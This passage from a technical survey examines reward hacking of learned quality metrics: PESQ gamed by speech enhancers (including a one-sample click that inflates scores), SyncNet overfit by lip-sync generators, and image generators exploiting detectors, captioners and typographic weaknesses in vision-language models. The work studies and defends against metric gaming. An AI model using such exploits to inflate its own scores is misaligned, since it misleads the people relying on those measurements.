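A PESQ of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, but the network had learned to add high-pitched artifacts, and most other measures were worse than for the noisy input. The SI-SDR, which compares the power of the speech with that of the distortion, was −19.8 decibels, meaning the distortion had about 95 times as much power. DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listener ratings without a clean original. The words remained about as intelligible as in the noisy input, measured by ESTOI and a speech recognizer's error rate.

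Ten audio experts then rated ten test recordings from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had produced each version. They preferred the network trained on squared error and rated the PESQetarian worst, below the untreated noisy recordings.

#### A click worth a place on the leaderboard

To find more flaws, de Oliveira and colleagues trained another network to maximize PESQ while making SI-SDR as bad as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording, which made the speech that followed inaudible.

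They then added the click without any network by changing only the first number in each noisy audio file to 666. PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have placed fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

The cause is in torch-pesq's source code. To match loudness, the metric adds up the squares of all the numbers in the recording. Suppose a three-second recording contains 48,000 numbers whose squares average 0.01, for a total of 480. A click of 666 adds 666², or 443,556, so the recording appears about 925 times as powerful as it is. This loudness error makes the metric greatly underestimate the noise. The metric doesn't penalize the click itself because it analyzes sound in short windows that fade in from zero, so the first number, which is the click, is multiplied by zero.

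This flaw is easier to repair than a neural network's blind spots. De Oliveira and colleagues replaced the sum of squares with an estimate based on the 85th percentile of the squared values, which one huge value hardly affects. The click had almost no effect on the modified metric, which still correlated at 0.973 with ordinary PESQ. But the PESQetarian's artifacts do not depend on the click, so the repair leaves other weaknesses in place.

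In a further experiment, the optimizer directly adjusted every audio sample in six noisy recordings for 25,000 steps. The clean originals were used only to compute the score from torch-pesq, a differentiable version of PESQ. Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. The optimized recordings contained distortion and louder noise than before. For some recordings, the torch-pesq score kept improving late in the run while the original PESQ declined, so the optimizer was also exploiting small differences between the two versions.

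### PESQ mixed with other losses

Most developers who train on PESQ combine it with losses that keep the output close to the clean recording. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this combination removes the harm, using two working systems.

The first system, SB-SGMSE+, is a diffusion-based model whose training can include the differentiable version of PESQ. The researchers compared models trained with PESQ weights of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. They tested them on VoiceBank-DEMAND, the source of the training data, and on EARS-WHAM, a harder dataset not used in training.

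| Measure | No PESQ | Medium weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ, familiar data | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.73 |
| PESQ, unfamiliar data | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| SI-SDR, familiar data | 19.4 | 13.2 | 7.7 |
| SI-SDR, unfamiliar data | 12.7 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| POLQA, familiar data | 4.32 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| POLQA, unfamiliar data | 2.98 | 3.13 | 2.77 |
| Strength in listening test | 0.534 | 0.371 | 0.095 |

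Twelve audio experts compared pairs of recordings and chose the one that sounded better. The last row summarizes their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. By this estimate, listeners would prefer the model without PESQ to the medium version about 59 percent of the time and to the high-weight version about 85 percent. POLQA, PESQ's successor, ranked the medium version first, so a developer relying on it would also have made the wrong choice.

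The second system, SEMamba, trains to raise the PESQ score predicted by a discriminator network, which keeps learning to predict the PESQ scores of SEMamba's latest outputs. Updating the discriminator alongside the generator is a standard defense against reward hacking, but it cannot correct flaws in PESQ itself because the discriminator is still trained to imitate PESQ.

Including this term raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar data but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on unfamiliar data. The discriminator was trained only on the familiar data, and it underestimated the scores of enhanced speech from unfamiliar recordings, predicting an average of 1.75 when the actual score was 2.16. Listeners preferred the version of SEMamba trained without the term, and chance would produce a preference at least that strong only about 3 percent of the time.

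Mixing in other losses therefore reduces the harm but does not remove it. With a modest PESQ weight and familiar data, listeners had little preference between models with and without PESQ. On unfamiliar data, the share of listeners' choices going to the models without it rose by about 15 percentage points. Adding PESQ did not clearly improve what listeners heard in any of these settings.

Many papers report PESQ alongside three composite metrics that predict ratings of the voice, the background noise and the overall sound. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59, 69 and 91 percent of the variation in these composites, respectively. A model that exploits PESQ will therefore usually improve all four scores, which readers can mistake for independent evidence of better speech.

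### Adversarially trained image metrics

Most work on making quality metrics robust concerns pictures. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) defends LPIPS with adversarial training, using attacks that slightly change one of the two distorted patches.

Agreement with people fell only slightly. It dropped from 74.6 to 70.9 percent on patches with traditional distortions such as blur and noise, and changed by less than half a percentage point on the other five kinds. The benefit was also modest. When an attack altered one patch by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, agreement on images produced by neural networks was 75.2 percent, compared with 70.0 percent for ordinary LPIPS. On automatically colored images, it was slightly lower than with ordinary LPIPS.

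R-LPIPS did less well in later tests with stronger attacks. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) used rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when a metric puts pictures in the same order as people do and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Under a demanding set of attacks called AutoAttack, R-LPIPS scored only 0.266, slightly above the 0.239 of ordinary LPIPS.

Gushchin and colleagues note that training a quality metric on attacked pictures raises a problem that does not arise with classifiers. An attack does not change the correct label for a picture of a dog, but it can slightly lower the picture's quality, making the original rating too high. Some earlier work lowered the rating by an amount computed with another metric, which an attack might also fool.

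Their *anchored* adversarial training instead uses the order in which people ranked the pictures by quality. Half the pictures in each training batch stay clean and serve as anchors. An attacked picture's score should still fall between the scores of the two anchors that people rated just below and just above its original. Training penalizes the largest violations.

They prove that no error in the batch can exceed the sum of three quantities: the largest error on the anchors, the largest gap in human rating between a picture and its nearest anchors, and the largest violation of the order. On a ten-point scale, these might be 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1, which would limit the error to 0.45. The proof covers only the pictures and attacks in that batch.

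The same paper introduces BiRQA, a small network that uses four hand-designed comparisons of the pictures, including SSIM and color differences. All the attacks in the table could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps.

| Metric | Clean pictures | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.239 |
| R-LPIPS | 0.858 | 0.266 |
| LPIPS with anchored training | 0.860 | 0.532 |
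| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.350 |
| BiRQA with anchored training | 0.941 | 0.597 |

Anchored training lowered BiRQA's rank correlation on clean pictures by only 0.013, but it increased training time from 105 to 259 minutes. After this training, the attack still removed over a third of BiRQA's rank correlation. Gushchin and colleagues did not train a generator against the metric, which would allow much larger changes than 8 brightness steps.

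### Filtering pictures before scoring

Another defense keeps the metric unchanged but filters the picture before scoring to try to destroy the adversarial pattern. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) tested 25 defenses of various kinds against 14 attacks. They used *no-reference* metrics, which score a picture without comparing it to an original and which they consider easier to attack.

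The table gives rank correlation with human ratings for some of the filters. An unaware attack targets only the metric. An aware attack also accounts for the filter, as generator training would if gradients passed through the filter.

| Filter | Clean pictures | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.453 | Not applicable |
| Mirror image | 0.768 | 0.710 | 0.356 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.651 |
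| Random noise | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.567 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 0.347 | 0.278 |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.466 |

Flipping the picture does not reduce the metric's agreement with people, and it works well against an attack designed without the flip in mind, because the attack's pattern no longer lines up with the features it was designed to trigger. Once the attack accounts for the flip, the defense is worse than none. The last column matters most for reward hacking.

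Differentiable JPEG did best there and lost only 0.019 on clean pictures. But Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin trained small networks to work through JPEG, and these still raised the scores of four metrics, so compression is not a dependable defense. Blurring gave no protection on average and reduced agreement with people even on clean pictures. Gushchin and colleagues concluded that no defense works in all situations.

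### Certified smoothing

A certified defense comes with a proof that small changes can move the score only so far. Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic BIQA*, add random noise to many copies of a picture, score each copy and take the median:

G(x) = median of M(x + r), with r drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here M is the original no-reference metric and σ is the noise strength. If a change to the picture has a total length of at most ε, the new median must lie between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.18 and ε = 0.36, these are about the 2nd and 98th percentiles, so the median cannot move far if the noisy scores are close together.

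The noise makes the metric less accurate. Across five metrics and one collection of photographs, smoothing at this strength lowered rank correlation with human ratings by 0.384 on average. Shumitskaya and colleagues therefore trained a network to remove the noise from each copy before scoring it, while preserving the order of human ratings. The network reduced the loss to 0.085, and the method guaranteed that the score stayed within a band about 4.3 percent as wide as the metric's full range. Each picture needed 2,000 noisy copies, which made scoring about 300 times slower.

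The guarantee also covers only very small changes. A 512-by-384-pixel picture has 589,824 color values, and a total change of 0.36 spread evenly over them changes each value by about an eighth of one brightness step.

Shumitskaya and colleagues tried the smoothed metric as an objective. They adjusted the pixels of 100 noisy pictures to raise the score, with a small penalty for pixel error. They used a very low learning rate to stay close to the range of the guarantee, and reduced the number of noisy copies to 100. The final error was 0.159 with their smoothed metric and 0.173 with the undefended one. Plain smoothing, without the noise-removing network, gave 0.176, so the improvement probably comes more from that network than from the guarantee.

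## A lip-sync detector as teacher: Wav2Lip and SyncNet

AdvFD improved image generators by continuing to train one of its scorers, but freezing the scorer worked better for Wav2Lip. Wav2Lip redraws a speaker's mouth in a video to match new speech, for example to dub a lecture into another language. Its scorer, a modified version of the SyncNet network, detects whether lips and speech match. When Wav2Lip's developers trained the scorer alongside the generator, it became much worse at detecting this.

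### How SyncNet detects a mismatch

Joon Son Chung and Andrew Zisserman introduced SyncNet in 2016. It takes a few consecutive video frames, cropped to the lower half of the face, and a short stretch of audio. Like CLIP, it turns each input into an embedding. A smaller distance between the two embeddings means a better match between the video and the audio.

Training needs no human labels. Any video of a person talking supplies matched pairs of frames and audio, and combining its frames with audio from a different moment gives mismatched ones. Training reduces the distance within matched pairs and increases it within mismatched ones. Both kinds of pair contain the same face and voice, so the network has to learn which mouth shapes go with which sounds.

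### Training a generator with a frozen expert

In *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020) built Wav2Lip to fix two weaknesses of an earlier system, LipGAN. LipGAN was trained partly to reproduce real frames pixel by pixel, but the lips account for less than 4 percent of this reconstruction loss, and the network began to reshape them only about halfway through training. LipGAN also had a discriminator that judged whether the lips matched the audio, but it was right only about 56 percent of the time on the test clips of LRS2, a standard collection of talking-face videos, where guessing would give 50 percent.

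Their replacement, which they call the expert, is a deeper SyncNet that looks at five color frames at a time. It compares the video and speech embeddings with the same cosine formula as CLIP. Neither embedding contains negative numbers, so the result lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability, P_sync, that the lips and speech match. After training on about 29 hours of LRS2 video, the expert was about 91 percent accurate on the test set. Prajwal and colleagues then froze it and trained the generator as follows:

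1. The generator receives a frame with the lower half of the face masked, another frame of the same person, and the speech. The masked frame gives the pose, and the other frame gives the person's appearance.
2. It fills in the masked half, and repeats this for five consecutive frames.
3. The expert compares the lower halves of these frames with the speech and outputs P_sync.
4. The gradient of −log P_sync passes back through the frozen expert and updates the generator.

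The full loss combines three terms:

L = 0.90 L_recon + 0.03 E_sync + 0.07 L_gen

L_recon is the average pixel difference from the real frames, and E_sync is the average of −log P_sync. Wav2Lip has no reference model, but L_recon serves a similar purpose by penalizing each output for differing from a real frame.

L_gen comes from a second discriminator. Training against the expert sometimes left the mouth blurry or slightly distorted, so Prajwal and colleagues added an ordinary GAN discriminator for visual quality. It takes no audio input, and its weights are updated throughout training. Adding it improved FID on LRS2 from 4.89 to 4.45 but made synchronization slightly worse.

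### Why freezing helped

To test the decision to freeze the expert, Prajwal and colleagues also trained versions of it alongside the generator, as LipGAN had done. They then measured how well each version distinguished matched from mismatched pairs of real video and audio.

| Frames per judgment | Trained alongside the generator | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% (LipGAN's discriminator) | 79.3% |
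| 3 | 72.3% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 91.6% |

They attribute this to visual artifacts in generated faces. A discriminator that learns to reject generated faces can do so by spotting the artifacts, without comparing lips and speech. It then accepts real faces paired with the wrong audio, because those have no artifacts, and barely penalizes the generator for wrong lip shapes.

The experiment updates the scorer in only one way, by labeling generated faces as fake even when their lips match the speech. The same labeling helped the visual discriminator because it is supposed to detect artifacts. An updated scorer can also learn to detect new ways the generator exploits it, so the result is stronger evidence against misleading training labels than against updating in general.

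### Better than real, according to SyncNet

Prajwal and colleagues also proposed two evaluation scores, which became standard. Both use the original SyncNet to compare a video with its audio at many time offsets. As Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025) explain in *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, the definitions amount to

LSE-D = min d_k

LSE-C = median d_k − min d_k

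Here d_k is the distance between the lip and speech embeddings when the audio is shifted by k frames. Lower LSE-D ("lip-sync error distance") and higher LSE-C ("confidence") are better. If the distance is 7 at the best offset and the median across offsets is 14, LSE-D is 7 and LSE-C is 14 − 7 = 7.

The expert that scores lip-sync during training and the original SyncNet that scores it at test time are separate networks, trained on different videos. But they have similar designs and were trained on the same task, so they may well share weaknesses.

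Fourteen people rated the results on videos from the web. The table shows their average ratings, from 1 to 5, for dubbed clips, along with ratings for real videos with their original speech.

| Version | Sync rating | Visual rating | LSE-D | LSE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipGAN | 2.98 | 3.91 | 10.61 | 2.86 |
| Wav2Lip without visual discriminator | 4.13 | 3.87 | 6.84 | 7.27 |
| Wav2Lip with visual discriminator | 4.08 | 4.12 | 7.32 | 6.85 |
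| Real videos | 4.83 | 4.91 | 7.77 | 7.05 |

People saw a large improvement over LipGAN. When they chose the most appealing version of each clip, the two versions of Wav2Lip together received between 92 and 95 percent of the votes in every category of video. People found the real videos clearly better synchronized than Wav2Lip's, but the real videos scored worse on LSE-D than both versions. Wav2Lip without the visual discriminator also beat real video on LSE-D on all three standard test sets, and on LSE-C on two of them. Prajwal and colleagues described Wav2Lip's synchronization as almost as good as that of real videos.

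Later generators widened the gap between the scores and human opinion. In *Lip Forcing*, Cho, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured LSE-C on 33 clips from HDTF, a collection of high-resolution talking-face videos. They also asked people to rate seven systems on 30 clips, some from a second collection.

| System | LSE-C | Sync rating | Visual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | 8.56 | 3.43 | 2.60 |
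| Diff2Lip | 8.35 | 3.15 | 2.25 |
| VideoReTalking | 8.22 | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| LatentSync | 8.10 | 3.96 | 3.54 |
| MuseTalk | 7.94 | 3.47 | 3.34 |
| Lip Forcing (larger version) | 7.59 | 4.38 | 4.33 |
| X-Dub | 7.58 | 4.40 | 4.13 |

Real video had an LSE-C score of 7.95. Four systems scored higher, but the two systems that people rated highest for synchronization scored lowest. The rank correlation between LSE-C and the sync ratings is −0.86. Cho and colleagues suggest that Wav2Lip and VideoReTalking overfit SyncNet at the expense of realism. Visual quality probably influenced the sync ratings too, since systems rated higher for visual quality were mostly rated higher for synchronization.

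### Comparisons with human judgment

In *A Comparative Study of Perceptual Quality Metrics for Audio-Driven Talking Head Videos*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked 15 people which of two generated videos had better lip synchronization. They kept the pairs on which at least 75 percent agreed and computed how often each metric favored the same video as the majority. Random guessing would score 0.5. LSE-D scored 0.28 and LSE-C 0.23, so both usually gave the better score to the video that most people had rejected.

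Overfitting to SyncNet does not readily explain this result. Participants chose Wav2Lip in about 62 percent of its comparisons, so a metric biased toward Wav2Lip should have matched their choices fairly often. The study used only four generators and ten source videos, too few to conclude that people generally prefer videos with worse SyncNet scores.

Two alternatives did better. The distance between mouth landmarks (points along the outline of the lips) in the generated and real videos scored 0.76, but it needs a real video for comparison. SparseSync, a network that estimates the time offset between sound and picture, scored 0.68 without a real video.

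Quignon and colleagues collected 3,519 votes on videos from 17 generators and found no significant correlation between either SyncNet score and human preference. Wav2Lip had top SyncNet scores but was among the systems people chose least. But voters were asked which video looked more realistic, which depends on much more than the lips. The study's own lip-sync metric, which compares mouth opening with loudness, had no significant correlation with the votes either.

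### Unstable scores on real video

SyncNet is also unreliable on unoptimized videos. In *Audio-driven Talking Face Generation with Stabilized Synchronization Loss*, Yaman, Eyiokur and colleagues (2023) ran Wav2Lip's expert on real, synchronized LRS2 clips and found that its similarity score fluctuated widely. A generator that produces correct lip movements can therefore receive a large penalty, which makes training unstable.

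*KeyFace* (2025) reports that SyncNet's scores also change markedly when the picture moves sideways by 75 pixels or rotates by 20 degrees, even though the lips still match the speech. Yet delaying the video by up to about 400 milliseconds has almost no effect on the scores, although Prajwal and colleagues note that people can notice mismatched segments as short as 50 to 100 milliseconds.

The insensitivity to delay probably comes from the formula. LSE-D and LSE-C both use the best offset in the search range, so a constant delay within that range doesn't affect them. A video whose speech always arrives a third of a second late could score as perfectly synchronized, and a better network would not prevent this degenerate solution.

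### Replacing the expert or its target

Yaman and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, AVSyncNet, is a larger network trained for the same task, and its scores are steadier on real clips. The second changes the goal from the highest possible score to the score of the real video. Apart from a small constant, the loss is

L = log( 1 + |x − y| / |y − d| )

Here x, y and d are the network's similarity scores between the speech and, respectively, the generated lips, the real lips, and the lips in the frame that supplies the person's appearance. The term d increases the penalty when that frame matches the speech, because the generator could then copy its lips.

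Suppose the real lips score 0.7 and the copied ones would score 0.2. Wav2Lip's loss falls from 0.36 to 0.11 as the generated lips' score rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The new loss is zero at 0.7 and rises to 0.34 at 0.9, so training no longer pushes the generated lips to score higher than the real ones.

Changing the target helped much more than changing the network. With SyncNet still scoring, the new loss reduced the mouth-landmark distance from 1.74 to 1.14 and FID from 8.16 to 5.27. Switching to AVSyncNet later reduced the distance only from 1.135 to 1.130 and FID from 4.02 to 3.83. LSE-C still rose to 8.37 with the new loss, above the 7.84 that Prajwal and colleagues measured for real LRS2 videos, although different face crops may account for some of the gap.

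*Audio-Visual Speech Representation Expert for Enhanced Talking Face Video Generation and Evaluation* (Yaman, Eyiokur and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, replaced SyncNet in the training loss with AV-HuBERT, a network trained first to predict hidden parts of talking-face recordings and then to read lips. This halved the mouth-landmark distance, from 2.42 to 1.19. LSE-C, now closer to a held-out measure because SyncNet was no longer in the loss, improved from 7.12 to 7.96. Ten people rated the new generator's synchronization 3.92 out of 5 and Wav2Lip's 2.91, although Wav2Lip had the higher LSE-C.

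Three new evaluation metrics in the same paper also use AV-HuBERT, which brings back the original problem. TalkLip, which was also trained on AV-HuBERT features, ranked first on HDTF under the metric that needs no real video, but people rated its synchronization at only 3.32.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

SyncNet remains in wide use despite these findings. In *Mask-Free Audio-driven Talking Face Generation for Enhanced Visual Quality and Identity Preservation*, Yaman, Eyiokur and colleagues (2025) call it the most common way to teach lip synchronization. They also train with Wav2Lip's expert, again using the real video's score as the target. *Audio-Visual Driven Compression for Low-Bitrate Talking Head Videos* (2025) weights its SyncNet loss at 0.03, the same as in Wav2Lip. *SyncDPO* (2026) still evaluates synchronization in speech videos mainly with LSE-D and LSE-C.

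Some newer systems use the scorer's output without its gradients. In Lip Forcing, Cho and colleagues train a fast generator to imitate a slower one and multiply each sample's update by exp(2R), where R is the frozen SyncNet's confidence. A sample whose R is higher by 0.5 therefore counts 2.7 times as much. This weighting raised LSE-C only slightly in the smaller version of the model, from 6.81 to 6.88. *Hallo-Live* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights but combines SyncNet with separate scorers for the picture and the naturalness of the speech.

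Other researchers have changed the scorer's inputs or training data. *DiaHeads* (2026) trains a SyncNet that takes as input 53 numbers per frame describing the jaw and facial expression of a 3D head, so it cannot directly pick up patterns hidden in pixels. In *SyncReward*, Guan, Ba and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on people's ratings of synchronization in 80,000 clips from eight generators. Like LipGAN's discriminator, this scorer learned from generated video, but its labels came from human judgments.

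On separate speech clips, SyncReward had a rank correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for the best existing synchronization metric tested. The comparison did not include SyncNet. Guan and colleagues also used several scorers to pick the best of 16 generated clips. Choosing by AV-Align, which compares the onset of sounds with peaks in motion, raised the AV-Align score from 0.31 to 0.45. In provisional results, choosing by AV-Align raised the clips' human preference score only from 32 to 36 percent, while choosing by SyncReward raised it to 64 percent.

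## Detectors, captioners and text readers as rewards for image generators

Lip Forcing learns from SyncNet's scores without using its gradients. Policy-gradient fine-tuning likewise needs only a score, so developers can reward an image generator with any program that returns a number, even if it isn't differentiable. They have used object detectors to look for the requested items, captioning models to describe the picture, and text readers to check the wording on a sign.

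### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

To reinforce an image that scored well, a developer wants to raise the probability that the generator produces it. For a diffusion model, that probability is too hard to compute because countless sequences of denoising steps can lead to the same image. Black and colleagues avoided this problem with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which treats each denoising step as a separate decision.

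At step t, the generator takes the prompt c and the noisy image x_t, predicts a mean μ, and draws the next image x_{t−1} from a bell curve around μ with standard deviation σ. The probability of this single draw has a simple formula. The scorer rates only the finished image x₀, and every step that led to it receives the same reward r. DDPO then changes the generator's weights θ in the direction

E[ r(x₀, c) Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

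In one dimension, the gradient of log p with respect to the mean is (x_{t−1} − μ)/σ². Suppose the generator predicted a mean of 0.50 and drew 0.53. A positive reward moves its future predictions up toward 0.53, and a negative reward moves them down. DDPO first subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so only images that score above average make the random draws that produced them more likely.

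Most of those choices had little to do with the score, so one image gives a very noisy signal. DDPO averages over 256 images per round. Its training objective also gives no further gain for changing the probability of any step by more than about one part in 10,000 before the generator draws new images.

### What DDPO's rewards produced

For their captioner reward, Black and colleagues asked LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, what was happening in each picture. A second model, BERTScore, measured how much of the prompt's meaning the answer contained. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, as in "a dolphin riding a bike". The original generator never succeeded with that prompt, but it improved by learning from prompts about other animals.

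The pictures also became more like cartoons, although the prompts did not specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly have been cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. Only the second explanation would be a bias in the scorer.

The turtles labeled "sixx ttutttas" came from a version of this experiment whose prompts asked for a certain number of animals. LLaVA took the number from the misspelled caption instead of counting the turtles. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*, and it first became known through CLIP, which identified objects by handwritten labels stuck to them instead of by their appearance. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that misleading text lowered accuracy by 26 percent on average in a test of 99 vision-language models. In CLIP,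 the weakness comes from specialized components in the later layers that pass information about written text to the final embedding.

When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for large JPEG files, it added noise until nothing recognizable remained. When they rewarded small files, the generator removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals in its images. They had no automatic way to prevent such results, so they looked through each generator's saved versions and chose the last one before the images deteriorated.

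DDPO reached a higher aesthetic score than guidance for the prompt "wolf", but the same predictor supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the result doesn't show that DDPO made better pictures. Across a wider set of animals, DDPO turned photographic images into artistic drawings, and the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artwork. Guidance took almost two minutes to generate each image, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned generator.

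### Passing gradients through the sampler

Reward-gradient fine-tuning replaces this trial and error by directly calculating how each weight should change. DRaFT, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, does this by backpropagating from the score through the scorer, the decoder and the denoising steps. It raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO.

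DRaFT worked best when gradients passed through only the last few of the 50 denoising steps, or just the final one. Gradients backpropagated through many steps can explode, which makes the updates unreliable. The generator uses the same weights at every step, so training on the last step still changes the whole sampling process.

DRaFT used the object detector OWL-ViT as the scorer to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market and add strawberries to bowls of fruit. In another experiment, the generator received prompts for animals such as a bear or a mouse, and a reward when the classifier ResNet-50 labeled the image as a cat. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired catlike textures. These images are adversarial, since a person would still see a mouse, but they look far more natural than the static that fools a classifier when an optimizer can set each pixel separately.

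### Does withholding gradients help?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues proposed in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) that methods with access to the scorer's gradients are more prone to reward hacking. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 in five ways on 1.5 million prompts from real users. The scorer was ImageReward, a network trained on human choices between images. People then compared the results on 400 prompts.

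| Method | Uses gradients of the scorer | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | Not applicable | 0.170 | 5.783 | Not ranked |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL, an earlier reward-gradient method, had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it fourth, and its images often had too much detail and fine noise. Reward-weighted training and RAFT both retrain the generator on its own images and favor those with high scores. RAFT uses only the best of the latest images, and its training became unstable.

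The most informative comparison is between DRaFT and Zhang and colleagues' policy-gradient method, which reached nearly the same ImageReward score. DRaFT lowered the separate aesthetic score, while the policy-gradient method raised it. But the policy-gradient method also kept training the generator on real images with its original objective to prevent over-optimization. That may explain the better result, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of using the reward model's gradients.

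*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that the problem follows from maximizing the expected reward. It says that both kinds of fine-tuning are vulnerable, so the method is not to blame. The average score can reach the highest possible score only if every output does. Without other constraints, the best generator therefore produces only top-scoring images, even if there is only one for each prompt.

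This holds even for a flawless scorer, but the paper uses "reward hacking" to mean a loss of variety. By that definition, a generator that produced the same excellent picture every time would be reward hacking, even though people might like the picture. The proof therefore does not show whether gradients lead to more images that people dislike.

Using the reward model's gradient probably affects which of its flaws an optimizer finds first. A policy gradient can reinforce only what the generator already produces by chance, such as some text or a plain background. A reward gradient can also push the generator toward fine patterns it would rarely have tried. But policy gradients can eventually reach fine patterns too, as shown by the noise in images that DDPO optimized for large JPEG file size.

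### Text readers

A text-reading reward checks whether the words in an image match those in the prompt. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compared two reinforcement learning methods using such a reward. Both raised reading accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, but people preferred the look of one method's images in 85.3 percent of comparisons. The accuracy score did not reflect this difference because it does not depend on how the rest of the image looks.

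*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some other reward models led a generator to add garbled, unrequested text to its images. The flaw resembles the misspelled "turtles" in DDPO's images, though the 2026 paper does not attribute it to a typographic attack.

### Rewarding detected objects

Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator with UniDet, an object detector, on more than a million prompts such as "an apple next to an avocado". The reward was the detector's average confidence that each requested object was present:

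r(x₀, c) = (1/|o|) Σ d(o, x₀)

Here |o| is the number of requested objects, and d(o, x₀) is the detector's confidence that object o is in the image. The improvement generalized to objects that were not in the training prompts, for which the average score rose from 0.102 to 0.231.

The formula leaves out much of what a person would check. It has no term for "next to", for the background, or for how well the generator drew each object beyond what the detector needs to recognize it. An image with one object detected at full confidence and the other missing scores 0.5, the same as an image with both objects detected at half confidence.

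### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues tested what happens to the qualities that a reward leaves out. They used Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, and fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. They compared four rewards:

- HPS, a version of CLIP trained to predict which images people prefer
- Grounding DINO, an object detector
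- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, that scorer's score rose steadily, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality, all fell. With HPS as the reward, HPS and the aesthetic score rose, but both measures of agreement with the prompt fell, and the run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The combined reward produced steadier, moderate gains. Three other metrics, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not improve consistently under any reward.

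These differences were visible in the images. HPS led to oversaturated colors, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centered on the requested objects. All four rewards led to malformed objects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

This meets the strict definition of reward hacking for the larger generator but not for the smaller one. On WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images, HPS training improved the 1-billion-weight version of Janus-Pro in consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. It made the 7-billion-weight version's images more attractive but less realistic and less consistent with the prompt. The larger version started with much better grades, so they had more room to fall.

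### Blindness to malformed objects

Hong and colleagues' test with pairs of clean and defective images helps explain why none of the rewards prevented these defects. The table gives the results on all 202 pairs for five of the eight scorers.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
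| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |

HPS did about as well as random guessing, which over 202 pairs typically lands within about seven of an even split. Grounding DINO failed differently, giving both images the same score in 143 pairs, though it favored the clean image in 46 of the other 59. It usually does not respond to defects because its task is to find objects, and a racket with a bent frame still counts as a racket.

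Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute such ties to compressing many human requirements into a single number. Very different outputs receive the same score, and training favors whichever is easiest to produce. Training on Grounding DINO's score does not push a generator toward a well-formed racket when a malformed one scores just as high.

### Mixing different scorers

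An ensemble can correct a weakness only if at least one member detects it. If the HPS and Grounding DINO scores are added, HPS alone determines the ranking of the 143 pairs on which the detector tied, and HPS did little better than chance overall. The combination can still prevent faults that either model detects, such as missing objects or dull colors.

Zhang and colleagues found this kind of benefit when they combined ImageReward, UniDet and a reward for generating people with varied skin tones. Training on ImageReward alone made skin tones less varied, and training on skin tone alone lowered the ImageReward score from 0.273 to 0.093. Training on all three improved all three measures, and on each the generator reached at least 80 percent of the specialized generator's performance. But the measurements came from the same three scorers used in training, so the experiment could not reveal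 a fault that all three miss.

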